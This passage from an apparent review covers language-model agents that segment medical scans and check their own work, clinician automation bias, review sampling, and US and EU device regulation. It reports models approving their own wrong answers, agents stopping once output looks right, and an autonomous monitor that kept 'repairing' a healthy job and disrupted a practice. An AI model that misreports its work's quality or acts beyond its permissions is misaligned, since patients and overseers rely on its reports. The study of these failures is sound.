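From this, Cao and colleagues conclude that the next advance will come from estimating mask quality without a reference, "not from another segmentation model". The experiments support part of this conclusion by showing that these agents can edit masks well when they know the effect of each edit. But the experiments gave the agents only the true Dice score, whereas an estimator would make mistakes. Adding random error to that score would have shown how accurate an estimator needs to be. All 14 pairs used Claude models, so it isn't known whether the GPT models, whose ratings were less accurate, would gain as much.

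Estimators and segmentation models are also less distinct than they sound. If an estimator could perfectly predict the Dice of any mask, a program could segment perfectly by searching for the mask with the highest predicted score, which would be the reference mask. An imperfect estimator could still help if judging which of two outlines is better is easier than drawing one, and the study gives no reason to rule that out.

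### Ranking patients and ranking revisions

The agents also tried to build such an estimator. In seven runs, an agent spent an hour training a model to predict Dice, using labelled scans, its program's masks for those scans and artificially damaged masks. The agent then consulted the model during review. Mean Dice was 0.709 with the estimator, 0.700 with self-review alone and 0.798 with the true Dice. Of 38 failed masks, the agents rescued 11 with the estimator, 10 with self-review alone and 36 with the true Dice.

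The estimators had looked good in development. Across all the validation masks, the rank correlation between predicted and true Dice was between 0.66 and 0.88. Among revisions of the same case, it fell to 0.25. An invented example with four patients shows how both can be true:

| Patient | True Dice, before and after the edit | Estimated Dice, before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92, then 0.90 | 0.88, then 0.91 |
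| B | 0.75, then 0.79 | 0.78, then 0.74 |
| C | 0.55, then 0.50 | 0.52, then 0.57 |
| D | 0.20, then 0.26 | 0.27, then 0.22 |

Across the eight masks, the rank correlation is 0.90, yet the estimator gets the direction of every edit wrong. Masks from different patients differ in score by at least 0.11, so an error of a few hundredths doesn't change the order of the patients. The two versions for one patient differ by only 0.02 to 0.06, so the same error can reverse their order. An estimator can also do well across patients by recognising blurred images or small lesions, which tend to give low scores, but this doesn't help it compare two masks of the same lesion in the same image.

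Other systems show a similar pattern. *nnInteractive Agent* (Isensee, Harsy and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Code and Codex mark 51 structures with rough lines on the scan, and a separate network turned the lines into 3D masks. Masks had an average Dice of about 0.7 when the agent's closing note expressed uncertainty and over 0.9 otherwise, so the notes were a good guide to difficulty. But the agents sent only two or three prompts per structure and stopped when the result looked right. A simulated user with access to the reference mask kept improving the result with every further prompt, up to the limit of five.

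*MISeg-Agent* (2026) reports that its diagnosis of errors became less reliable as the masks improved and the remaining errors shrank. Its agent decides whether to continue, but a user has to approve each change to the mask.

### Checking answers about medical images

The same overconfidence appears when a model checks an answer in words. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open-weight models on five datasets of medical visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image, such as where an abnormality lies. Each model answered a question and then, in a new session, received the image, the question and its own answer, and judged whether the answer was correct.

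On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, they were more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

The models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. The researchers gave every wrong answer to all six models without saying which had written it. After they allowed for some models being more lenient in general, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher for a model's own wrong answers. In the study of C programs in the previous section, the models showed no such preference. One possible reason is that a model misreads an image in the same way each time, though Jin and colleagues don't claim to have identified the cause.

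Two obvious remedies failed. Hiding the answer and having the model solve the question again produced an answer that repeated the original error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. Strengthening the image's influence on the output left the models accepting more than 60% of their wrong answers on average. In a separate test, the researchers swapped each image for a similar one from the same dataset. The models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 70.4% of the correct ones, so they relied somewhat on the image but hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

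When the models used their own verdicts to revise their answers over five rounds of self-verification, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the answers that were wrong at the start were still wrong, and still accepted, at the end.

Jin and colleagues propose a repair called MirageCheck, which rechecks only the answers that a model has accepted. It works in three steps:

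1. The model answers the question again without seeing its original answer. If the two answers differ, it writes a neutral question about what in the image would tell them apart.
2. A new session of the same model receives the image and this neutral question, but neither answer, and records what it observes.
3. Another session receives the recorded observation and both answers in random order, without the image, and decides which answer the observation supports. The original answer survives only if it is the one supported.

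For example, if the original answer places a nodule in the left lung and the new one places it in the right, the neutral question might be which side of the spine the nodule is on. The session given the image then has no proposed answer to agree with.

Averaged over the five datasets, MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best earlier method. (The abstract gives a smaller reduction of 14.6 percentage points, which doesn't match the table of results.) MirageCheck also accepted fewer correct answers. The published averages imply that it accepted about 62% of correct answers, compared with about 84% for ordinary self-verification. At the models' initial accuracy of 41%, roughly 48% of the answers MirageCheck accepts would still be wrong, compared with about 55% for ordinary self-verification.

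On MedXpert-QA, the hardest dataset for every method, MirageCheck accepted fewer wrong answers but was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the five-round loop, it kept accuracy at 41.3%, preventing the decline but not improving the answers.

These models are much weaker than the agents that reviewed segmentations. In one experiment, they were asked whether a marked region was left or right of an image's centre, or above or below it. They answered correctly in only 57% of attempts, even though they were given the coordinate that settled the question. The exact error rates are therefore unlikely to hold for a current frontier model. But both studies show that a model can look at the right image and still approve its own mistake.

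### Choosing between prepared corrections

*Taurus* (Hu and Sharma, 2026) applies a related idea to masks of the aorta on CT scans. An automated program outlined the vessel, and a language model reviewed the result. In the first version, the model looked at the mask and could correct it only with a fixed set of commands, such as painting or erasing a region. Its review raised the typical score on only two of six datasets, by 0.013 and 0.022, and two reviews of the same case could easily differ by more than that.

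In the final version, fixed checks search for errors that the program often makes, such as drawing an aneurysm at half its size. When a check finds one, the model chooses from possible corrections already drawn on the scan. In one example, the choices were aneurysm outlines of 121, 114 and 113 mL. On 38 test cases, review raised the median score from 0.647 to 0.805, improving 24 cases and worsening 5.

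That figure makes the improvement look more uniform than it was, because the median change in an individual case was only 0.025. Hu and Sharma also designed the final version after reading records of earlier attempts on the same 38 cases, so it may do less well on new scans. The result still suggests that models are better at choosing between specific alternatives than at searching a mask for unspecified faults. But this approach requires someone to anticipate the errors and write a check for each one.

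The model also gave each case a verdict, which could send the case to a person. In 17 scans, the header contradicted the anatomy, and the program ran without stopping but placed the aorta on the spine. The model flagged all 17 by looking at the images, but it often missed less obvious failures. The verdicts separated failed from acceptable masks with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.85 on two datasets, including the one with the faulty headers. On the remaining four, the AUC was between 0.50 and 0.63, little or no better than chance. Repeated reviews of the same case also often disagreed.

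### Estimating quality without a reference mask

In *Beyond Pixel Agreement*, Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked language models for a simpler judgement: whether to accept or reject a mask. They tested the models on 96 of 479 two-dimensional slices whose masks, drawn by nnU-Net, had been rated for usability by clinical experts. The prompt told the model to consider what the organ should look like, then assess the outline's appearance and anatomical plausibility, and finally give an overall score.

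Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, agreeing with the experts on 78% of the masks. Its published precision and recall imply that 58 of the 96 masks were acceptable and that it accepted 50 of those, but also accepted 13 of the 38 unacceptable ones, about a third. Llama 4 Maverick accepted only one unacceptable mask but rejected 36 of the 58 acceptable ones, so a person would still have to check most of the masks.

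Sheng and colleagues report that Gemini beat ResNet50, an image classifier trained for the task, which scored 73%. This comparison is doubtful because ResNet50 and the language models may not have been scored against the same labels. ResNet50's precision and recall imply 39 masks in the class it was meant to detect, while the language models' figures imply 58. Even if ResNet50's figures refer to the rejected masks, there should be 38 of those, not 39.

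Newer estimators predict a score instead of a verdict. In *Large-Scale Label Quality Assessment for Medical Segmentation via a Vision-Language Judge*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built SegAE, which predicts the Dice score of masks for 142 structures on CT. To train it, they saved a segmentation network at different stages of its training, which gave them millions of masks ranging from poor to good, each with a known Dice score. On test scans, SegAE's predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.902, and it took 0.06 seconds per mask. On a separate dataset with artificially shrunken or enlarged masks, the correlations were 0.850 and 0.775.

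SegAE is accurate enough to search a large collection for bad labels, which is what it was designed for, but probably not to guide revisions. If true Dice varies between masks with a standard deviation of 0.25, a correlation of 0.902 leaves a typical error of about 0.11. When given the true Dice, the agents in the matched experiment gained only about 0.03 per round after the first, much less than that error. Some of SegAE's error would be the same for two versions of a mask and cancel out when they are compared, but its developers report no test on competing revisions of one case.

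Another approach is to compare the mask with one from a second network. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026) uses agreement between two separately trained networks to estimate the quality of masks of polyps, which are growths in the bowel. Agreement predicted quality better than measurements of the mask's shape, which can't detect a polyp-shaped mask in the wrong place. It also did better than running one network repeatedly on altered copies of the image. However, the two networks may agree on a wrong mask if the same faulty code has flipped or rescaled the scan they both receive.

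Simple quality formulas are easier to inspect, but a wrong segmentation can also satisfy them more easily. For dental images, *Beyond Ground Truth* (2026) calculates a quality score as 40% network confidence, 40% outline sharpness and 20% connectedness, with a penalty for an unrealistic area. A connected, sharply outlined mask of the wrong tooth could score very well if the network was confident in it.

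*Region-Normalized DPO for Medical Image Segmentation under Noisy Judges* (2026) comes closer to what a revising agent needs, because it compares different masks of the same image. A network generates several candidate masks, an estimator ranks them, and the network trains on those preferences. The method scales each update by the region where two masks differ, since the rest of the image doesn't help determine which is better. It assumes the estimator is unreliable, and it uses the rankings to train a network, so an incorrect ranking doesn't directly determine an individual patient's mask.

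All these methods evaluate only the mask, so none of them would catch the program that segments the 9.6 mL lesion correctly but reports its volume as 5.0 mL. SegAE is especially unsuited to this error because it resizes every slice to 256 × 256 pixels before scoring, which removes the physical scale.

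## What is lost when no clinician reviews the output

People can catch errors that pass every automatic check, but which errors they catch depends on what they look at. An engineer can read the code, a radiologist can compare the mask with the scan, and a doctor who knows the patient can judge whether the final number makes sense.

### Three kinds of human review

| Error | Engineer reading the code | Clinician viewing the mask on the scan | Clinician who knows the patient, reading the number |
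|---|---|---|---|
| Mask on the wrong organ | Unlikely to notice | Notices | Notices only if the number is odd |
| Volume formula ignores voxel spacing | Notices | Can't notice | Notices if an earlier measurement disagrees |
| Brain scan and mask flipped left to right | Notices if familiar with both axis conventions | Often misses it | Notices if the symptoms point to the other side |
| Bin width of 64 on a PET scan | Notices only with the study's protocol | Can't notice | Can't notice |
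| Same patient in training and test sets | Notices | Can't notice | Can't notice |

Anyone who knows the anatomy can see on the scan that a contour is on the wrong organ. An engineer would probably miss it, because the mistake often comes from the trained network's weights, millions of numbers that nobody can read like code. The engineer has the advantage with the faulty volume formula, because the mask itself is correct.

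A clinician who knows the patient can sometimes catch errors that execution checks and self-verification both miss. Each half of the brain controls the opposite side of the body, so a doctor whose patient has a weak right arm would question a report that puts the tumour in the right hemisphere. The doctor would also question a tumour volume of 5.0 mL if last month's report gave 9.5 mL and the patient had received no treatment since.

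Without clinician review, a pipeline loses its main protection against masks that don't match the anatomy and numbers that are implausible for the patient. Removing review makes no difference for errors like the wrong bin width, which clinicians are unlikely to notice anyway.

### Why escalation misses silent errors

Many systems use escalation, in which a program handles routine cases and passes doubtful ones to a person. NeuroAgent does this when it can't repair a failed step. A case reaches the person only if an automatic check has flagged it. The program that reports 5.0 mL for a 9.6 mL lesion raises no flag, so even a careful radiologist would have no chance to catch the error.

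*Interpreting Selective-Review Coverage for Head-and-Neck Auto-Contours* (Moon, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example from 3,968 masks of head-and-neck organs that nnU-Net had drawn for radiotherapy cases at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona. Two machine-learning models each sorted the masks into those that could pass and those that needed review. Both models passed all 1,167 masks that nnU-Net had left completely empty even though the reference mask contained an organ.

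The definition of an error counted empty masks as free of error. One of its criteria flagged a predicted mask if the radiation dose inside it differed by more than 20% from the dose inside the reference mask. An empty mask has no dose to compare, so this criterion did not flag it.

Empty masks made up about 76% of everything the models passed. If a person had reviewed them, the share of cases that skipped review would have fallen from about 38% to 9%. A department that tracked only this share would have thought the system was saving four times as much work as it safely could.

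The masks came from four stages of nnU-Net's training, including an early one, so these figures don't show how often a fully trained network returns an empty mask. Nobody re-examined the masks to find out why they were empty.

A stricter threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. In a controlled test, deliberately emptied masks had such low risk scores that any threshold strict enough to exclude them all also excluded every usable mask.

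Escalation can also go wrong within a single mask. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) studies systems that warn a reviewer which parts of a mask may be wrong. Most wrong pixels lie in thin bands along the outline, so a system can meet an overall target by flagging those bands. Suppose a mask has 1,000 wrong pixels, 950 along the outline and 50 in a missed second lesion. A system that flags 900 of the outline pixels and none of the lesion has found 90% of the errors. The paper sets separate targets for errors near the outline and errors far from it.

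### One fault in every patient

If a radiologist measures 500 patients' tumours and makes errors in 2% of them, ten patients get a wrong volume. Some of these volumes are too large and others too small, so the errors partly cancel in the group's average. A program that ignores a voxel spacing of 0.8 × 0.8 × 3.0 mm reports about half the true volume for all 500 patients, so the average is also about half the true value.

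If two radiologists each make independent errors in 2% of cases, both will be wrong about the same patient in only 0.04% of cases, so a second opinion can reveal most errors. Rerunning a faulty program doesn't provide this protection, because it gives the same wrong answer. Even separately written programs can share a fault, as when six runs in the eye-clinic study left out the same 184 eyes.

One properly measured patient is enough to expose a fault that affects everyone, but the team must then recalculate every earlier result, which requires a record of the program version that produced each one. A fault that affects only some patients is harder to find. The program that assumes 1 mm pixels when it can't find the spacing in an "enhanced" DICOM file makes errors only on scans from certain machines, so the reviewer has to see one of those scans to find the error.

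### What a sample of 50 cases can show

A hospital that can't review every result can review a random sample. If a share p of all cases contains a visible error, the probability that n random cases include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 2% of cases contain errors and a hospital reviews a sample of 50, the probability that the sample includes at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. The hospital would miss the problem more than a third of the time. To raise the probability to 95%, it would have to review 149 cases.

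Finding no errors in 50 cases shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 6%. If the true rate were 5.8%, a sample of 50 would still contain no errors 5% of the time. At that rate, a hospital with 10,000 scans a year would get about 580 faulty results annually.

Both calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only half, the chance of finding one falls from 64% to 39%, and an error rate as high as about 12% could still occur with a clean sample. If the reviewer looks only at masks and the fault is in the volume formula, the chance of finding it is zero, even if the reviewer checks all 10,000 scans.

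Reviewers can miss visible errors. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an earlier experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists didn't notice it. A reviewer checking the edge of a liver mask could similarly overlook a stray patch elsewhere.

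A random sample can miss a fault that affects only one scanner. Suppose a hospital has five scanners, and only one, which takes 2% of the scans, produces files that trigger the spacing fault. A random sample of 50 scans would include none from that scanner 36% of the time. Taking ten scans from each scanner guarantees that the reviewer sees some of the affected ones, though the reviewer would still have to measure the lesions to notice the fault.

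### Testing the reviewers

Clinician review needs testing like any other safety check. The main concern is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too heavily on automated output and discounting contradictory information. The strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. The experiments below tested how well people notice wrong results from software, though none involved imaging code written by a language model.

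#### Correcting an outline

Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, tested physicians who correct masks in adaptive radiotherapy, where software redraws the treatment target to fit the patient's anatomy on the day and a physician must approve the result. The researchers gave 13 physicians outlines of bladder cancer targets that different algorithms had transferred from one scan to another. They focused on 13 stretches where two algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm and nearby landmarks showed the true position.

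In 151 of 169 comparisons, the outline that started worse was still worse after the same physician corrected both. On average, about 70% of the original error remained, so a 10 mm error would shrink only to 7 mm. The most effective physician left 43% of the error, and the least effective left essentially all of it. Physicians with more than two years of contouring experience did somewhat better than beginners.

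Combining the corrections of all 13 physicians into a consensus outline still left about 62% of the error. This suggests that adding reviewers doesn't help much when they all start from the same wrong outline. The study took place at one hospital and used cases selected for their large errors, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary cases.

Starting from the same outline also makes reviewers agree more with each other, which can be mistaken for accuracy. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two oncologists outlined the treatment target by hand and later by correcting the output of commercial software. The Dice score between their outlines rose from 0.78 by hand to 0.89 with the software. But their scores against an expert consensus fell, from 0.85 to 0.81 for the first oncologist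 and from 0.83 to 0.80 for the second.

The corrected outlines of the bladder and hip bones were about as good as the manual ones or slightly better, probably because those organs have clear edges. Arjmandi and colleagues also note that the oncologists may have knowingly accepted an outline as good enough. The new treatment plans that the researchers designed around each set of outlines all met the clinical criteria.

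#### Checking a number

In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a system that automatically outlines organs and plans prostate radiotherapy. A user enters only the dose, the targets and the margin, which is the extra width treated around the target to allow for movement. The correct margin was 4 mm towards the back and 6 mm elsewhere. The researchers entered 3 mm in every direction in 4 of 20 plans, and also entered some wrong doses. A wrong margin resembles a silent error in code because it produces a smooth, plausible outline that is slightly too small.

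Five medical physicists then reviewed the plans. They never questioned a correct dose, and Court and colleagues report that the physicists caught 80% of the wrong ones, although the paper's counts for the separate rounds suggest about 70%. They did much worse on the margins. Two physicists didn't comment on margins and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four but accepted only 2, 5 and 10 of the 16 correct margins. Labelling the outlines as having a standard or non-standard margin didn't help.

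A wrong number can mislead doctors even when the rest of the report contradicts it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases, each with written findings and an estimated risk of cancer. Junior residents chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For senior residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. The cases included no images, so the study tested only how residents weigh a number against a written description.

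#### Finding disease on a scan

Errors of omission may be especially hard to catch, because nothing on the screen draws attention to them. A July 2026 study in *Radiology* used 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI had missed a cancer and 14 with false alarms (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). Readers' median sensitivity for the cancers the AI missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. With the AI, they also looked at those cancers less often and more briefly (AuntMinnie, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*). If someone checking masks had the same sensitivities, the chance of finding an error in the sample of 50 would be 51% without the misleading suggestion and 32% with it.

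In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), false alarms mainly affected the least experienced readers. Nine radiologists each read 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without commercial software. Where the software marked a normal vessel as an aneurysm, the three least experienced readers confidently called it normal in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the software. The three most experienced readers did so 19 times both with and without it. The software also raised overall sensitivity from 0.88 to 0.97 and cut the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds.

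Experience gave less protection in a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures compare good advice with bad advice rather than with no advice, so the drop includes any benefit of the good advice.

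*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, found that accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. On those figures, the feedback would help on average unless it was wrong more than about three-quarters of the time. This is reassuring for software that makes occasional mistakes, but a program with the wrong volume formula can be wrong for every patient.

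*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists used lung pathology software. A wrong prediction turned a correct diagnosis into an incorrect one in only 12 of 5,264 assisted readings (0.2%), partly because the software was wrong in only 120 readings. In at least 81 of those, the pathologist had also been wrong without the software, so at most 39 correct diagnoses could have been lost. When the software was wrong and the pathologist had been right without it, the pathologist therefore changed to an incorrect diagnosis at least 31% of the time.

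### Where review is slow, inconsistent or unavailable

Without automation, the work often falls to people who are short of time or make mistakes. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* cites earlier work finding that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average, and that even experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle but important errors. Manual contouring is slow, and *A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction for efficient review* notes that results vary with the person's experience and the image quality. Some clinics have too few specialists to review everything. Court and colleagues' planning system is meant for clinics in low- and middle-income countries.

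Experts can also disagree about the right answer. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), a radiologist and two residents independently graded arthritis on 50 knee X-rays. Their kappa on the five-point scale was 0.181, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After discussion, they put 23 of the 50 images in the doubtful grade between healthy and diseased.

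This disagreement changed how much the AI appeared to help. When 51 school students graded the same images with help from an imperfect classifier, their accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% according to the dataset's original labels. On the 27 images that the panel considered clear, it rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could have been chance. A hospital that compares a program with one clinician's opinion could similarly mistake ordinary disagreement for a software error, or a software error for ordinary disagreement.

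Temple and Rowbottom, in *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, found extremely few gross failures when commercial software outlined organs in the head and neck. They suggest that inspecting every outline may soon be unnecessary, provided that the workflow includes sufficiently accurate quality checks. That is reasonable for a fixed product with a measured failure rate, but it is a poor argument for skipping review of a program newly written by a language model, because nobody has measured how often that program fails.

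The case for automation is stronger in research on tens of thousands of scans, which no clinician would have time to read. A wrong result there affects the study's conclusion before it affects any patient, and the team can check a sample before publication.

### Substitutes for reviewing every case

A team can run a second program on the same scans and compare the results. The second program should come from a different source, such as an established library. Given the same mask, two correct programs should compute almost exactly the same volume, so results of 5.0 mL and 9.6 mL would expose the spacing fault.

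The comparison is less clear when each program draws its own boundary. Some physicists in Court and colleagues' study recreated the margins in their own planning software and rejected correct plans because the results differed slightly from the original system's. The researchers consider agreement within 1 mm a reasonable expectation. For a round lesion of 9.6 mL, moving the boundary in or out by up to 1 mm gives a volume between 7.6 and 12.0 mL, so the volume tolerance has to cover that range.

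A program can reject values outside a permitted range, which would stop a volume of 40 litres but not a plausible, incorrect volume of 5.0 mL. The system that Court and colleagues tested limited the values a user could enter, but it still accepted the wrong 3 mm margin. Comparing a patient's successive scans gives a tighter limit. If a hospital replaced its old program with a faulty one that halved volumes, an untreated tumour would seem to halve between visits, and this comparison could flag the change. The comparison no longer catches the error once the faulty program has measured both scans.

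A program can abstain when it lacks the information it needs to give a result. Moon and colleagues tested a simple rule that sent a mask to review if it was empty or if any required measurement was missing. On 5,981 masks from 100 patients, the original model had passed all 544 empty masks. With the rule, it passed none of them and still passed all 1,034 usable masks it had passed before. But it also still passed 12 masks with dose errors, because their measurements were present.

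In a separate test, the researchers hid the dose measurements for 218 good masks. Without the rule, the model still passed 133 of them. An explicit rule should therefore send cases with missing information to review, because a model trained to estimate risk may estimate low risk when information is missing.

A team can monitor for drift by tracking the program's average output and investigating when it changes. Suppose tumours average 20 mL with a standard deviation of 20 mL. The average of 50 patients then has a standard error of about 2.8 mL. If a library update made the program ignore the spacing, the average would fall to about 10.4 mL, a drop far larger than chance would explain. But a fault affecting 2% of patients would move the average by only 0.2 mL, and a fault present from the first day would cause no change.

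Monitoring can also cover the reviewers. *ESR Essentials*, which gives recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, suggests recording the Dice scores of a segmentation model and the time radiologists spend correcting its masks. If the scores of an unchanged model rise while correction time falls, the radiologists may have started to accept its masks too readily.

Checks flag only the kinds of failure that someone anticipated, so finding the errors they miss requires reviewing unflagged cases too. If a team reviewed 50 flagged and 50 random unflagged cases each month, it could estimate the error rate in each group. If it found no errors in the 300 unflagged cases reviewed over six months, it could estimate that the error rate among all unflagged cases was below about 1%, provided that the program hadn't changed and the reviewer had recognised every error.

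For some of the random cases, a clinician should measure the lesion from scratch in the hospital's usual viewing software before seeing the program's answer. Guberina and colleagues' results suggest that a reviewer who starts from the program's outline will leave much of its error in place. An independent measurement avoids this and tests both the mask and the volume formula. It takes longer than approving an outline, so it is practical only for a sample. The team can also plant a few wrong results among the rest, as Court and colleagues did, to measure how many the reviewer catches.

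### Oversight without reading every line

Even these substitutes depend on software that can fail silently. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe how this happened at a healthcare practice. Its operator had no formal training in software engineering but used coding agents to build a platform for notes, scheduling and payroll. The platform didn't analyse images. She couldn't realistically oversee the system by reading its code, so she had to control it in other ways. The researchers interviewed her twice and examined six months of project records.

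For each new feature, the operator approved the approach before an agent wrote the code. The code then had to pass tests, and another agent reviewed it in a new session. She tried the result in a private copy of the system and decided whether to release it. The agents never had access to the real patient data. For difficult decisions, she could ask models from several companies the same question without showing them each other's answers.

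She told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes," so she also had old failures recreated to confirm that the tests would catch them. For an imaging pipeline, this would mean removing the voxel spacing from a working volume formula and confirming that the phantom test fails. Ferris and Bonilla compared the platform's checks with four outside security references and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items.

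Several of the checks had nevertheless given false reassurance. Some backup monitors confirmed that backup steps had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. By that method, a pipeline that processed 90 of 100 scans correctly and returned nothing for the other 10 would have a pass rate of 100%. The empty masks at the Mayo Clinic went unnoticed in much the same way.

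The operator's inspection worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved correctly, but failed for properties she knew about only through other software, such as the state of a backup. Similarly, a clinician can compare a mask with the anatomy but can't check a texture feature that way.

This is a single case, and it doesn't show that the workflow reduced the number of faults. The agents that reviewed the code came from the same family of models as the agents that wrote it, so both may have overlooked the same faults.

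The most serious incident came from a monitor that could act by itself. It misclassified a long-running job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's work. Ferris and Bonilla therefore ask whether a check's permissions are limited enough that a wrong result can't immediately do harm. In an imaging pipeline, a monitor could hold back a suspicious tumour volume until someone has measured the lesion, but it shouldn't be able to change the volume.

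## What medical device rules require of generated code

In the United States and the European Union, the medical device rules that apply to a program depend mainly on its intended use. If doctors use a program to measure tumours and choose treatment, the same rules apply whether a person or a language model wrote it. The rules differ between research software, a hospital's own tools and products for sale.

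### Why US law treats image analysis as a device

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a medical device partly by its purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016 Congress added section 520(o), which removed some decision-support software from that definition. As printed in the U.S. Code, paragraph (1)(E) excludes software that analyses medical information, supports a health professional's decisions and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exclusion does not apply to any function intended to "acquire, process, or analyze a medical image".

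The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) divides the exclusion into four criteria, and software must meet all four to qualify. A program fails the first if it makes measurements on a scan, identifies structures or determines the size of a suspected nodule. The guidance's examples of devices include software that calculates the fractal dimension of a skin lesion, a measure of its irregularity, to judge whether the lesion is malignant. A radiomics pipeline with the same purpose would also be a device.

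Software that fails the first criterion doesn't qualify for the exclusion, even if it meets the fourth by letting a professional check its reasoning. For example, the guidance classifies software that turns CT or MRI scans into a radiotherapy plan as a device, even though a professional reviews the plan.

Splitting a pipeline into two programs may exclude only one of them from device regulation. For example, one program might measure a lesion on CT, and a second might read "9.6 mL" in the radiologist's report and list follow-up options. The second may qualify for the exclusion because FDA counts a radiology report as medical information, but the first is still a device. If one product does both and the second function qualifies, FDA can't regulate that function as a device, but it may consider how that function affects the first.

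FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a small correction on 29 January. The new version is more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey quotes the researcher Bill Lotter, who expects little effect on traditional radiology AI because software that analyses images directly is still a device. The guidance isn't binding, but the image exception is in the statute, so only Congress can remove it, though FDA can choose not to enforce some requirements.

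### Research, hospital tools and products in the United States

An imaging script that fails the exclusion is a device only if it also has a medical purpose. A script that measures stored scans for a research paper and returns no results to the patients' doctors is generally outside device law.

If researchers use patients to test whether a program is safe or effective, the rules for investigational devices apply. The U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use* requires researchers to have the testing plan reviewed, usually by an ethics committee, and, with limited exceptions, to obtain informed consent. FDA's regulations exempt some non-invasive diagnostic tests if an established method confirms the diagnosis. A study might therefore be exempt if a radiologist measured every lesion independently and doctors relied on that measurement.

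The Code of Federal Regulations puts software products for image segmentation, registration and complex measurement in Class II, the middle of three risk classes. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* explains that such software goes through 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Software that detects or diagnoses disease falls into separate categories, some with extra requirements.

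The rules are less clear for a tool that a hospital builds for itself. Federal law exempts licensed practitioners from registering with FDA, and so from filing a 510(k), if they make a device solely for use in their own practice. The exemption fits a radiologist who runs her own script on her own patients, but it's harder to apply to a hospital whose AI team supplies a program to every department.

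The exemption for custom devices applies only if the device treats a condition so rare that clinical trials would be impractical, and the maker produces at most five units of that type a year. If an agent wrote a new program for each of 500 lung cancer patients, the programs wouldn't qualify, even though each was written for one patient.

### The European Union's device and AI laws

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also covers software with a medical purpose. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A program that measures tumours to help decide on surgery could therefore be in class IIb. Before selling software in class IIa or higher,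 a manufacturer needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to check devices.

Article 5(5) gives hospitals an exemption that US law lacks. A hospital can make and use its own device without a notified body, on several conditions:

- It doesn't transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It has a suitable quality management system and documents the device's design, manufacture and performance.
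- It explains in writing why no equivalent product on the market can meet the needs of its patients at the appropriate level of performance.
- It publishes a declaration about the device, reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems.

The third condition could be difficult for a tumour-volume program to meet, since commercial products already measure volume. The condition refers to patients' needs, so lower cost alone looks like a weak justification. A hospital that gave its generated script to a separately owned hospital would also lose the exemption.

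Even an exempt program must meet the relevant safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the Regulation. These include repeatable and reliable results, and development that follows current good practice in risk management, verification and validation.

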